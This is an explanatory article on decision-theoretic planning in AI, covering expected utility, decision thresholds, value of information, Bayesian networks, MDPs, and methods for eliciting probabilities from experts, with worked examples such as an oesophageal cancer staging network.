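# Decision-theoretic planning in AI: eliciting probabilities and utilities, and where the numbers are unreliable

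## What does a planner need probabilities and utilities for?

In decision-theoretic planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program chooses a course of action by combining the probability of each possible outcome with its utility, a number for how good that outcome would be. Utilities are scaled so that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The ideas come from decision analysis, which helps people such as doctors and engineers make difficult choices, and AI researchers have applied them to robots, diagnosis and machine repair.

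The probabilities and utilities can come from experts, users and designers, from an algorithm that infers them from recorded behaviour, and from a language model prompted for them. The planner's calculations contain no check for bad numbers, so it will still use them to produce a "best" plan. How much harm this does depends on how the planner uses the numbers.

### Planning for a goal

A classical AI planner uses neither probabilities nor utilities. Its input is a description of the starting situation and the goal, and a list of operators, which are actions with preconditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of operators that achieves the goal. In the standard classroom exercise, a monkey is in a room with bananas hanging out of reach and a box it can stand on. The plan is to walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb up and eat. If the room contains four boxes, there are four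 such plans, and the goal alone gives no basis for choosing among them.

Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, assigned a utility of 200 to eating and a negative utility to every step, which was enough to identify the box with the highest total utility. They then made some of the boxes out of cardboard, which collapses under the monkey. With the best-placed box, the plan is worth 126 if the box is wooden and −69 if it is cardboard. At an 80% chance of wood, the plan is worth 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87 on average. A worse-placed box can now be the better choice if it is more likely to hold. The utilities and probabilities determine how much more likely it has to be, which was 11 percentage points for one pair of boxes.

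Twenty years later, most planning research still used goals alone. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed three AI planning conferences of the 1990s and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and clearly defined success. In 55 of them, success meant "simple goal satisfaction", meaning that all plans that achieve the goal are equally good. This definition leaves out many ordinary requests. For example, someone who wants three library books would still like the other two if one is out on loan, and someone who wants a job done by noon may accept it five minutes late.

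An obvious repair is to look for the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal. It helps less than one might think. Write c for one complete way that events could unfold under a plan P. The expected utility of the plan is

EU(P) = Σ_c P(c | P) · U(c)

and Haddawy and Hanks had shown in earlier work that ranking plans by their chance of success agrees with ranking them by expected utility only if U takes just two values, a high one whenever the goal holds at the end and a low one whenever it does not. So a goal already is a utility function, a very coarse one. A designer who writes down a goal and nothing else has still made a choice about utilities, namely that lateness, fuel and half-finished work count for nothing.

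Goals have lasted, though, because they guide the search for a plan. A planner can work backwards from a goal, looking at each point for an operator that would bring about the missing condition. An arbitrary utility function offers no such guidance, and in the worst case the planner has to generate complete plans and score them one by one. Haddawy and Hanks wanted utility functions that kept the goals explicit but also accounted for deadlines, partial success and the resources a plan uses.

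### Why the average, and what the theorems guarantee

To compute expected utilities, a planner needs some way to find out how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking from best to worst is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10, a dry walk with it 5, and a soaking 0, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

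A person's preferences over lotteries can be used to build a utility scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), somebody choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The two scales hold the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, because each value on the second is four times the value on the first plus one. Only the zero and the unit of a utility scale are free choices, so a utility of 0 has no special meaning. One person's 10 is also not comparable with another person's 10, so a planner that adds up several people's utilities needs a further assumption about how their scales compare.

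All of this supposes that people value a lottery at its average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1940s, derived that supposition from four conditions on preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
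- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.

For anyone who meets all four there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as that person does.

This theorem assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are known, as they are in roulette. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* distinguishes such choices, made under risk, from choices under uncertainty, where the decision-maker has no known probabilities. Most planners face uncertainty, so Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem applies to them instead. Savage considered acts, each of which leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world, and set out a longer list of conditions on preferences among acts. Preferences that meet these conditions fit exactly one assignment of probabilities to the states, together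 with a utility function whose zero and unit can again be chosen freely. Two of the theorem's assumptions are easy to break in practice, namely that the choice of act doesn't change the probability of the state and that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

Philosophers disagree about how binding the conditions are. A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone whose preferences ran in a circle would trade around it, pay a little for the last swap, and end up with the original item and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. If the person cannot rank them, an interviewer who presses for an answer will still get a number, but it may not correspond to any preference the person has.

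Both theorems secure coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities, utilities and choices agree with one another, whether or not the probabilities are accurate. An engineer who is certain that worn bearings last forever can satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Even when a person is coherent, the probabilities that Savage's construction yields may not be what the person really believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants this, but holds that real beliefs and desires best explain why the numbers fit.

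### A machine that may fail

Suppose a planner controls a machine that may be about to break down. It can stop the machine for maintenance or let it run. A needless stop costs 2,000 in lost production, and a missed failure costs 48,000.

| | A failure is coming | No failure is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 2,000 |
| Run on | 48,000 | 0 |

The top-left entry is zero even though stopping a machine that is about to break still leaves a repair to pay for. The table omits the repair bill because it is the same under either action, and subtracting the same amount from both entries in a column never changes which action is better.

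Write p for the probability that a failure is coming, c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (the needless stop) and c_FN for the cost of a miss. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP and running on has an expected cost of p · c_FN. The two are equal at

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 2,000 / (2,000 + 48,000) = 0.04

The planner should stop the machine if the probability p of a fault is above the decision threshold of 0.04, and let it run if p is below. If p is 0.06, stopping has an expected cost of 0.94 × 2,000 = 1,880 and running has an expected cost of 0.06 × 48,000 = 2,880, so the planner stops the machine even though it is 94% likely to be fine. If the estimate had been 0.03, the planner would have let the machine run.

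The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, here 24 to 1, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for programs that sort cases into classes, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more likely. Medicine uses a similar threshold, with the harm of treating a healthy patient in place of the cost of a needless stop, and the benefit of treating a sick patient in place of the benefit of averting a breakdown.

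Using money in place of utility here also assumes that a loss of 48,000 is exactly 24 times as bad as a loss of 2,000. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000 but a pauper could not, because the same sum matters more to someone who has little. A small workshop that would go bankrupt if it lost 48,000 ought to rate that loss as more than 24 times as bad as losing 2,000. If it rates the loss as 49 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.02.

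### Paying to find out

A third option is to order an inspection, for 500, that reveals with certainty whether a failure is coming. The plan then has two steps, and the second depends on the inspection's result: stop if a failure is coming, run on if not. The table lists no further cost in either case, so the whole plan costs 500. That is 1,380 less than the 1,880 for the best plan without an inspection.

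Decision analysts call the expected gain from learning something before a decision the value of information. At p = 0.06, the value of perfect information about the machine is 1,880, which is the most anyone should pay for the inspection. In general, it is the smaller of 2,000(1 − p) and 48,000p. It peaks at 1,920 at the threshold and shrinks as p moves away in either direction, because the planner becomes surer of what to do. An inspection priced at 500 is worth buying if p is between about 0.01 and 0.75. Outside that range, the planner should skip the inspection, running the machine if p is lower and stopping it if p is higher.

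Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the same pattern for doctors, with one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. They allowed for tests that are unreliable or carry risks of their own. Because the middle region is wide, a planner can choose the first step even when an expert cannot say whether the chance of failure is 3% or 30%.

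Gathering information can also lower a plan's value. Feldman and Sproull gave the monkey two ways of checking whether a box was wooden. Thumping it from close by cost 10 and was always accurate, but raised the plan's value only from 87 to 88. Looking at it from a distance cost 20 and was right nine times in ten, and it lowered the value to 69. Both results assume that the monkey gives up if the box is no good. A test is more useful when the monkey has a back-up plan, such as trying another box if the first appears to be cardboard.

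### Models for larger problems

A table is enough for a problem with two states and two actions. Larger problems need models that break the table into pieces, and four such models are common.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which arrows run from causes, or parents, to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes a network fragment for a type of airliner, in which a bearing fault can cause smoke from the engine. With a fault, the probabilities of heavy, moderate and no smoke are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Without one, they are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. Since heavy smoke is 75 times as likely with a fault as without, a report of it multiplies the odds of a fault by 75. The network has no utilities, so it can be used to calculate how likely a fault is but not to decide what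 to do about it.

An influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to the probabilities. *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of node. Chance nodes carry probability tables as before, decision nodes represent the planner's choices, and value nodes carry the utilities. An arrow from another node into a decision node means that the planner knows that node's value when it decides. In the airline's diagram, the decision is whether to replace the engine at once or attempt a repair on the aircraft. The smoke report comes before the decision, and the utility balances the cost of the work against having the aircraft ready on time. These diagrams can get big, as with IctNeo, which models the treatment of jaundice in newborn babies for a public hospital in Madrid.

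An influence diagram has to spell out every decision in advance, which is practical for a treatment with three stages but not for a robot that works all year. A planner for the robot can instead use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward function. The reward function gives the utility that the planner collects at each step and adds up over time. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Operations researchers had been using MDPs since Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) did much to connect this work to AI, partly by showing that classical planning is a special case of an MDP in which the effects of actions are certain and all the reward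 comes from reaching the goal.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the planner can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. Bellman's equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = R(s) + max_a [ −C(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, C(s, a) is the cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The planner can start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It is elicited like the other numbers, but its meaning is ambiguous, since it can represent either a preference for earlier rewards or a probability of 1 − γ at each step that the process ends.

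An office robot, the running example used by Boutilier and colleagues, shows what the equation does. This version has a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and free actions. Delivering the mail always works and earns 1 for every step after that. Delivering coffee works only 30% of the time and earns 3 per step. Suppose the robot's hands are empty. With two actions left, it should fetch the mail and deliver it, which is worth 1, against 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the coffee. With three actions left, it should fetch the coffee, because it has time to try delivering it twice. If the first attempt succeeds, the robot collects 3 twice, and if it fails, the second is worth 0.9, so the plan is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, against 2 for the mail. The best action changes with the time remaining, even though the probabilities and rewards stay the same.

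In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the planner cannot see the state and relies on observations that may be wrong. It keeps a probability for every state, called a belief, and updates the belief after each observation. To do this, it also needs the probability of each observation in each state. The robot's mail sensor, for example, misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. If the machine inspection, which costs 500, made errors at the same rates, an alarm would raise p from 0.06 to 0.54 and a clean result would lower it to about 0.005. These values lie on opposite sides of the 0.04 threshold, so the planner should still act on the result. The plan would then cost about 824, made up of 500 for the inspection, 94 in expected false alarms and 230 in expected misses. This is more than the 500 for an error-free inspection but still well below 1,880.

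| Model | Probabilities | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A table for each variable, given its parents | None |
| Influence diagram | The tables of the chance nodes | The tables of the value nodes |
| MDP | Transitions between states under each action | Rewards and action costs |
| POMDP | Transitions, observations and the starting belief | Rewards and action costs |

### How many numbers

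The machine needed one probability and two costs. The office robot is hardly more complicated to describe. It has five possible locations, five degrees of tidiness in the lab, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. But that makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, so the full table of transitions for one action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries, and the tables for the robot's seven actions have more than a million in total. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of each table. A problem described by twenty yes-or-no facts alone has about a million states and a trillion transitions per action, which is too many to elicit from an expert or any other source.

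The approach is still workable because each fact usually depends directly on only a few others. Whether mail arrives, for example, does not depend on where the robot is. Boutilier and colleagues write the action of moving counterclockwise as a Bayesian network that links each fact at one step to its causes at the step before, which reduces the 160,000 entries to 66. A policy of moving around and delivering coffee on the way, in which location and coffee affect each other, takes 118. The planner also needs fewer utilities. If the rewards depend only on waiting mail, unanswered coffee requests and the state of the lab, there are 20 combinations to value instead of 400 states, and if the three rewards simply add up, nine numbers are enough.

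The saving depends on each variable having few parents. A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so one with ten parents needs 1,024. Bielza and colleagues give a medical example in which the total cost of treatment, on a five-point scale, depends on five treatment decisions with three options each. That variable needs 3⁵ × 4 = 972 numbers (four per row, because the fifth follows from the rest), though rearranging the graph can reduce the number. Leaving out an arrow also asserts that one variable has no direct bearing on another. Bielza and colleagues warn that removing an arrow for simplicity can misrepresent the problem, and the remaining tables then have no entry where an expert could correct the mistake.

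## How are probabilities obtained from experts?

A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities that a planner needs, but someone still has to supply them. If there are plenty of records, a program can estimate the probabilities by counting cases. Otherwise, the network's builders have to ask experts. This is called elicitation, and the person who asks the questions is the elicitor. Decision analysts have good methods for carefully eliciting a handful of probabilities, but a network may need thousands, which causes most of the practical difficulty.

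### The steps of an elicitation

The elicitor first has to define the event precisely. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes a network of about 30 nodes for root disorders in apple trees, built with a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years. For the node representing damage to the tree, Henrion defined "temporary damage" as a 25% loss of fruit this year, and "permanent damage" as a 60% loss this year and 15% in every later year. Without those definitions, the pathologist might have assumed a light loss for one question and a heavy one for the next, and the answers could not have been used in the same probability table.

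Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, advises choosing experts who helped to draw the graph, because they already agree on what its variables mean, and cites research suggesting that about three experts is best. Many experts are reluctant at first because they suspect that someone will check their numbers and find them wrong. The elicitor has to explain that an answer only needs to express what the expert believes. It also helps to have the experts practise on events whose true frequencies are known, so that they see how far off their estimates are and get used to the form of the questions.

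During the interviews, the elicitor clears up misunderstandings and writes down remarks that do not fit the answer sheet. For instance, an expert may say that they cannot judge a probability without knowing some further fact, which means the graph is missing an arrow.

Some consistency checks are simple arithmetic. The probabilities in each row of a table must add up to 100%, and an expert who gives a breakdown a 30% chance should give "no breakdown" 70% when asked separately. Repeating every question on another day would show whether the answers are stable, but this takes too long with a thousand numbers. A quicker check is to show the expert the rows of a table side by side and ask whether the differences between them look right. These checks all test coherence, but accuracy is harder to test because many variables in a network describe things that nobody observes directly.

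In the last step, revision, the elicitor enters some typical cases into the network and compares its conclusions with the expert's. If the two disagree, either could be wrong. Henrion's pathologist had overestimated what a fungicide was worth in several typical orchards, and accepted the network's lower figure after going through its reasoning. A sensitivity analysis, which varies each number to see whether the result changes, shows which answers are worth rechecking with the expert.

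### Scales, frequencies and lotteries

The quickest way to get a probability from an expert is to have them mark it on a line numbered from 0 to 100. The elicitor might ask a cancer specialist, "How likely is it that a patient with this kind of tumour can swallow only liquids?", and the specialist puts a cross on the line. Experts tend to dislike writing down a number because it suggests more precision than they feel they have, and a cross is less of a commitment. But people tend to put their crosses near the middle of the line, and they space them evenly when they mark several on the same line.

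A frequency question asks for a count: "Picture 100 patients with this kind of tumour. How many of them can swallow only liquids?" Many people find counts easier to handle than probabilities and are more likely to notice when their answers for all the alternatives add up to more than 100. However, the expert must be able to picture 100 such patients.

With a lottery, the expert never states a probability at all. The elicitor asks, "Would you rather win a holiday if this patient's tumour is longer than 6 cm, or win it with a 30% chance?" Whoever loses gets a chocolate bar in either case. The elicitor then adjusts the 30% until the expert has no preference. Write q for the chance at which that happens and p for the expert's probability of a long tumour. The two lotteries are then equally good, so

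p · U(holiday) + (1 − p) · U(chocolate) = q · U(holiday) + (1 − q) · U(chocolate)

and therefore p = q, however much the expert likes holidays or chocolate, provided that the holiday is better.

Another version of the question replaces the second lottery with a guaranteed sum of money, so the utilities no longer cancel. Suppose an expert would accept a guaranteed $2,000 in place of a bet that pays $10,000 if the tumour is long and $1 if it is short. The elicitor infers a probability of about 0.2 that the tumour is long. But a cautious expert who thinks the probability is 0.3 might accept the same $2,000, so the answer depends on the expert's attitude to risk as well as their belief.

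A probability wheel is a disc with a red sector and a spinning pointer, and it requires no prizes. The elicitor asks the expert, "Which is more likely, a tumour longer than 6 cm or the pointer stopping on red?" and resizes the sector until the expert cannot choose. Small probabilities are hard to elicit this way because a 1% sector spans only 3.6 degrees and a 2% sector 7.2, and few people can tell which is closer to the probability of a rare event.

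Renooij knew of no systematic comparison of these methods for Bayesian networks, and comparisons in other fields had conflicting results, so it was unclear whether the slower methods give better numbers.

### The oesophageal cancer network

The Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam treats 80 to 100 patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus. In the 1990s its doctors used a standard protocol, based on only a few variables, to choose a therapy. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes an influence diagram meant to fit the therapy to the individual patient. Drawing the graph with two of the institute's oncologists took about two years. The diagram had one decision node and over 70 chance nodes, and it needed almost 3,000 probabilities.

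The team first looked for these probabilities in patient records and the medical literature. The cancer is rare in the Netherlands, so there were too few records. The literature reported many probabilities, but hardly any were usable (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002, *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*). A paper might report that 70% of patients with the cancer are smokers, when the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Other papers gave the probability of a symptom in patients with some condition but not in patients without it, or did not describe the population they had studied. There were no figures for stages of the disease that nobody can observe.

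That left the two oncologists, who had little experience expressing their knowledge in numbers. The team began with the 40 nodes that describe the tumour and its spread, which needed about 1,000 probabilities. They tried the standard methods one after another.

The oncologists complained that the scale, a line labelled only at 0, 50 and 100, gave them "very little to go by". They had to mark the probabilities for all the values of a variable on the same line, and their marks were suspiciously well spaced. The questions were in mathematical notation, with the event to the left of a vertical bar and the patient's characteristics to the right. The oncologists confused the two sides, even in later interviews. Frequency questions avoided the notation but required them to picture 100 patients with the same rare combination of features, which they found nearly impossible.

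Lotteries worked no better. Many described situations that were hard to imagine or unethical, such as winning a holiday if a patient dies. The algebra is also invalid in such a case because, like Savage's theorem, it assumes that the holiday is worth the same whether the patient lives or dies. And each lottery took too long for the team to do several thousand of them. The team spent over a year, on and off, on these attempts.

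### Words beside numbers

The method that finally worked put each question in plain words beside a printed vertical scale. For one question, the oncologists considered a patient with a polypoid tumour (one that bulges into the oesophagus) less than 5 cm long, and judged how likely it was that the tumour had grown into the muscle layer of the wall but no further. Because the question was about a single patient, they didn't have to imagine a hundred patients.

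The scale had numbers on one side and words on the other. The team had earlier asked people which expressions of probability they commonly used, had others put the seven most frequent ones in order, and then worked out the distances between them from comparisons of every pair. Translated from Dutch, the result was:

| Expression | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
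| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

Questions about the same row of a table were on sheets that the oncologists could spread out. They answered the easiest ones first and divided what was left of the 100% among the others. They thought in numbers when they were sure and in words when they were less sure. The team reported a rate of 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. That must be the rate for marking the scales alone, because the 900 probabilities in the finished part of the network took five interviews of about two hours each, or roughly 90 an hour overall. The elicitors also spent about ten hours preparing for each interview.

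The words caused one misunderstanding. The two experts read "improbable" as 5% or less, while the scale put it at about 15%, because oncologists rarely call anything impossible, especially to patients, and say "improbable" instead. This did no harm because the numbers made the meaning clear, but with words alone, the mistake could have changed a decision. For example, suppose a planner should stop a machine if the probability of a failure is above 0.04. If an engineer calls a failure "improbable" and means 3%, the machine should keep running, but a planner that converts the word to 15% will stop it.

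Some builders still start from words alone. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a network for robots that assess injured people, built with three experts who each had more than ten years of field experience in emergency medicine. The experts made statements such as "a lower extremity amputation almost always causes severe hemorrhage", and the engineers turned them into table entries. The experts then reviewed the draft model, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand. Such a review will catch an entry that makes the model behave oddly, but it is less likely to catch one where the engineers took a statement to mean 90% and the expert meant 98%.

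The oncologists also devised their own shortcut. After giving the probabilities of the four depths of invasion for a polypoid tumour, they said that patients with an ulcerating tumour of the same length were "10% worse off". The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth would be one level deeper. If the probabilities for the polypoid tumour were 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, those for the ulcerating tumour would be 27%, 39%, 22% and 12%. The team derived 241 of the 900 probabilities from remarks like this.

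### Testing the network

The hospital's records contained too little data to supply the probabilities, but the team could use them to check some. The team estimated 368 of the 900 probabilities from the records, and in 250 cases (68%) the oncologists' figure lay within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. If the oncologists had known the true probabilities, the share should have been near 95%. The intervals were wide, 0.25 on average, which made the test easier to pass. But when none of the patients had the feature in question, the formula gave an interval of zero width, so an answer of 2% counted as a miss even if the estimate was based on only five patients.

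The printed scale also seems to have influenced the answers. Six of the ten figures the oncologists gave most often were printed on the scale. They said an extra mark at 40% would have been useful, but they answered 40% only seven times.

The team also tested the network as a whole by entering each patient's test results, computing the most likely of the six stages of the disease, and comparing it with the stage in the patient's record. In the 1999 paper, the two agreed for 94 of 155 patients, or 61%. The project's later papers report a lower figure for a first test, 80 of 156, or 51%. Always guessing the most common stage would have been right for 28% of patients.

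The team then found many faults in the patient records. Ten patients had the wrong stage. For others, the record gave the stage found during surgery but only the test results from before it. Often a record mentioned that the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes without saying which test had shown this, so the team had no test result to enter. After the team had corrected the records, entered these facts and added three missing variables, van der Gaag and colleagues reported that the model gave the correct stage for 132 of 156 patients, or 85%.

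A separate report, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues' *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*, gives 134 of 156 for a similar retest and says this is probably slightly too favourable to the model. Of the 54 additional successes, 32 were at stage IVA, the second most advanced, where the network recognised only 6 of 42 patients at first and 38 of 39 after the corrections. The team describes changes to the records and the graph, but not to the oncologists' original numbers. So we can infer little about the quality of those numbers from the rise from 51% to about 85%, except that rough ones were good enough once the network had the right facts. The oncologists also helped correct the records used to test their own judgements, though the team examined every patient's record, including those the network had already got right.

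### Noisy-OR: eleven numbers in place of 1,024

When a network needs many probabilities, analysts can ask experts questions that are quicker to answer, or ask fewer questions. A yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes has a table of 1,024 rows, and no expert has a separate opinion about each row. The noisy-OR model fills in the whole table from one number per cause, plus a base rate for causes the network leaves out.

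It rests on two assumptions. Each cause, when present, has some probability of being enough to produce the effect on its own, and whether it is enough does not depend on which other causes are present. The effect then fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so the probabilities of failure can simply be multiplied. Write p₀ for the base rate and pᵢ for the probability of the effect when cause i is the only one of the listed causes present. Then

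P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · Π (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₀)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. The division by 1 − p₀ is there because the expert's figure for each cause already includes the background causes.

Henrion tried this on late-season growth in apple trees, which makes them vulnerable to cold. The causes were late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn. The pathologist had filled in all eight rows of the table, giving a 10% chance of late growth with none of the causes, 60% with only a warm autumn, 80% with only late pruning, and 90% with those two together. The formula gives 1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91 for the last case. Four numbers would have been enough for the whole table. Extended versions of the model handle variables with more than two levels, and for damage to the root tissue one of them needed 10 numbers instead of 54. Henrion found the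 results very similar to the pathologist's direct answers. For another symptom, where 5 numbers replaced 18, the largest difference was 0.15, which is small for many purposes but would matter a good deal near a decision threshold.

Noisy-OR gives wrong probabilities when causes interact. Suppose a worn bearing alone gives a machine a 30% chance of seizing up, and low oil alone gives it a 20% chance. If there are no other causes, noisy-OR puts the chance with both problems at 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. An engineer may know that a machine with both problems nearly always seizes up, but noisy-OR has no parameter for the combination. It also can't represent a cause that protects against another.

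In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) consider the independence assumption usually too rigid to represent what experts believe about complex systems. They propose sorting the causes into groups that have to act independently of one another, while causes within a group may interact freely. Ten yes-or-no causes in five pairs would need at most 5 × 4 = 20 numbers, and the bearing and the oil could go in the same pair. Someone has to know which causes belong together, but experts generally find such questions about how the machine works easier than questions about probabilities.

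In *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks*, Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2015) traced how errors from a noisy-OR table spread through the rest of a network. They showed that careless use of the noisy-OR model can leave the network's final probabilities poorly calibrated, but they also found conditions under which using it purely for convenience is reasonable, even though its assumptions are false.

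### Orderings and bounds

Experts who are reluctant to give exact probabilities will often say with confidence that one event is more likely than another, or that a probability lies between 10% and 25%. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (Druzdzel and van der Gaag, 1995) describes a way to use such statements directly.

Their example is a small network about HIV infection with four yes-or-no variables: infection, needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use. These can combine in 16 ways, so a list of 16 probabilities that add up to 1 fully describes the population. Each statement an expert makes about the population rules out some of these lists. If 0.5% of the population is infected, the probabilities of the eight combinations that include infection must add up to 0.005. If needle sharing makes infection more likely, the list must satisfy four inequalities, one for each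 combination of intercourse and condom use.

A program then generates lists at random, throws away any that conflict with the expert's statements, and carries on until it has enough. In one run, Druzdzel and van der Gaag put in four pieces of information:

- People use condoms only during intercourse.
- Intercourse is more common than needle sharing.
- Infection is likelier among people who share needles than among people who have intercourse.
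- Between 10% and 25% of infected people have shared needles.

Each of the 10,000 collected lists that fitted the expert's statements implies a value for every entry in the network's tables. Each entry therefore has 10,000 values, and the planner can use their average. The spread of those values shows how narrowly the expert's statements constrain the entry. For the chance of infection in someone who shares needles and has unprotected sex, the statements allowed anything from 0 to 1, so bounds alone would have been useless, but some values turned up much more often than others.

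However, the program treats all lists as equally likely before the expert says anything. When the expert says little, the average mostly reflects that starting assumption, and the planner receives a precise-looking number that nobody believes. A later method, in *Maximum entropy based quantification for probability elicitation*, also takes constraints from experts but chooses the single set of probabilities that assumes nothing beyond them. It still has to fill the gaps by a rule, and both methods treat the result as a first draft to take back to the expert.

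Sampling is harder for large networks because every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the length of the lists, so Druzdzel and van der Gaag break a large network into small groups of variables and treat each separately. If no list fits the expert's statements, the statements contradict one another. Druzdzel and van der Gaag regard this as useful, because the elicitor can show the expert the conflict and ask which statement to give up.

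### Groups of experts

The two oncologists discussed each question and marked the scale together. Working together lets experts correct each other, but one may dominate, or both may settle on a figure that neither would have given alone. An analyst can instead question experts separately and combine their answers, but then the experts learn nothing from each other.

Group protocols try to get the benefits of both. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, used one called IDEA to estimate the harm that criminals could do with the help of AI, mainly through cyberattacks. There is little historical data on such harm, so they break it down into quantities that experts can judge: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The protocol's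 name stands for its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, which may differ from the first or not.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts don't have to agree. Because the second estimate is also private, they can change their first estimate if the discussion convinced them, or keep it if they merely felt outnumbered. Murray and colleagues ask for a most likely value and a range around it, then use simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the final result. They are also exploring language models as additional estimators, because few people know both AI and the field at risk. How much weight each expert should get in the last stage depends on how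 accurate the experts are.

Drury and colleagues point out that IDEA and similar protocols, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), reduce bias but do not reduce the number of judgements. The protocols in fact increase it. With five experts, two rounds, and three figures for each estimate, each probability takes 30 answers, so the 900 probabilities of the oesophageal cancer network would have taken 27,000.

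## How accurate are experts' probabilities?

An expert's probabilities can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Researchers test their accuracy by asking about events whose outcomes the researchers know or will soon learn, then comparing the answers with the outcomes. A single answer is little evidence either way. If an engineer gives a breakdown a 6% chance and the machine then breaks down, the engineer may have misjudged the risk, or the breakdown may have been bad luck. With many answers, researchers can check whether the expert is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the events the expert gives a 70% chance actually happen.

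Good calibration alone does not make an expert useful. If 6% of a factory's machines fail every month, an engineer who answers 6% for each of them is perfectly calibrated but does not help the planner choose which one to stop.

### Measuring calibration

For yes-or-no events, researchers group the answers by stated probability and count how often the events in each group happened. For quantities, they ask for ranges. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains the classical model, a method for this that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity, and the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them. The low and high values form a 90% range. Some of the questions are calibration questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers the analysts can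 check.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value should fall outside its range. There is a 7% chance that three or more will, a 1% chance that four or more will, and a 0.2% chance that five or more will. Three misses could easily be bad luck, but five probably aren't.

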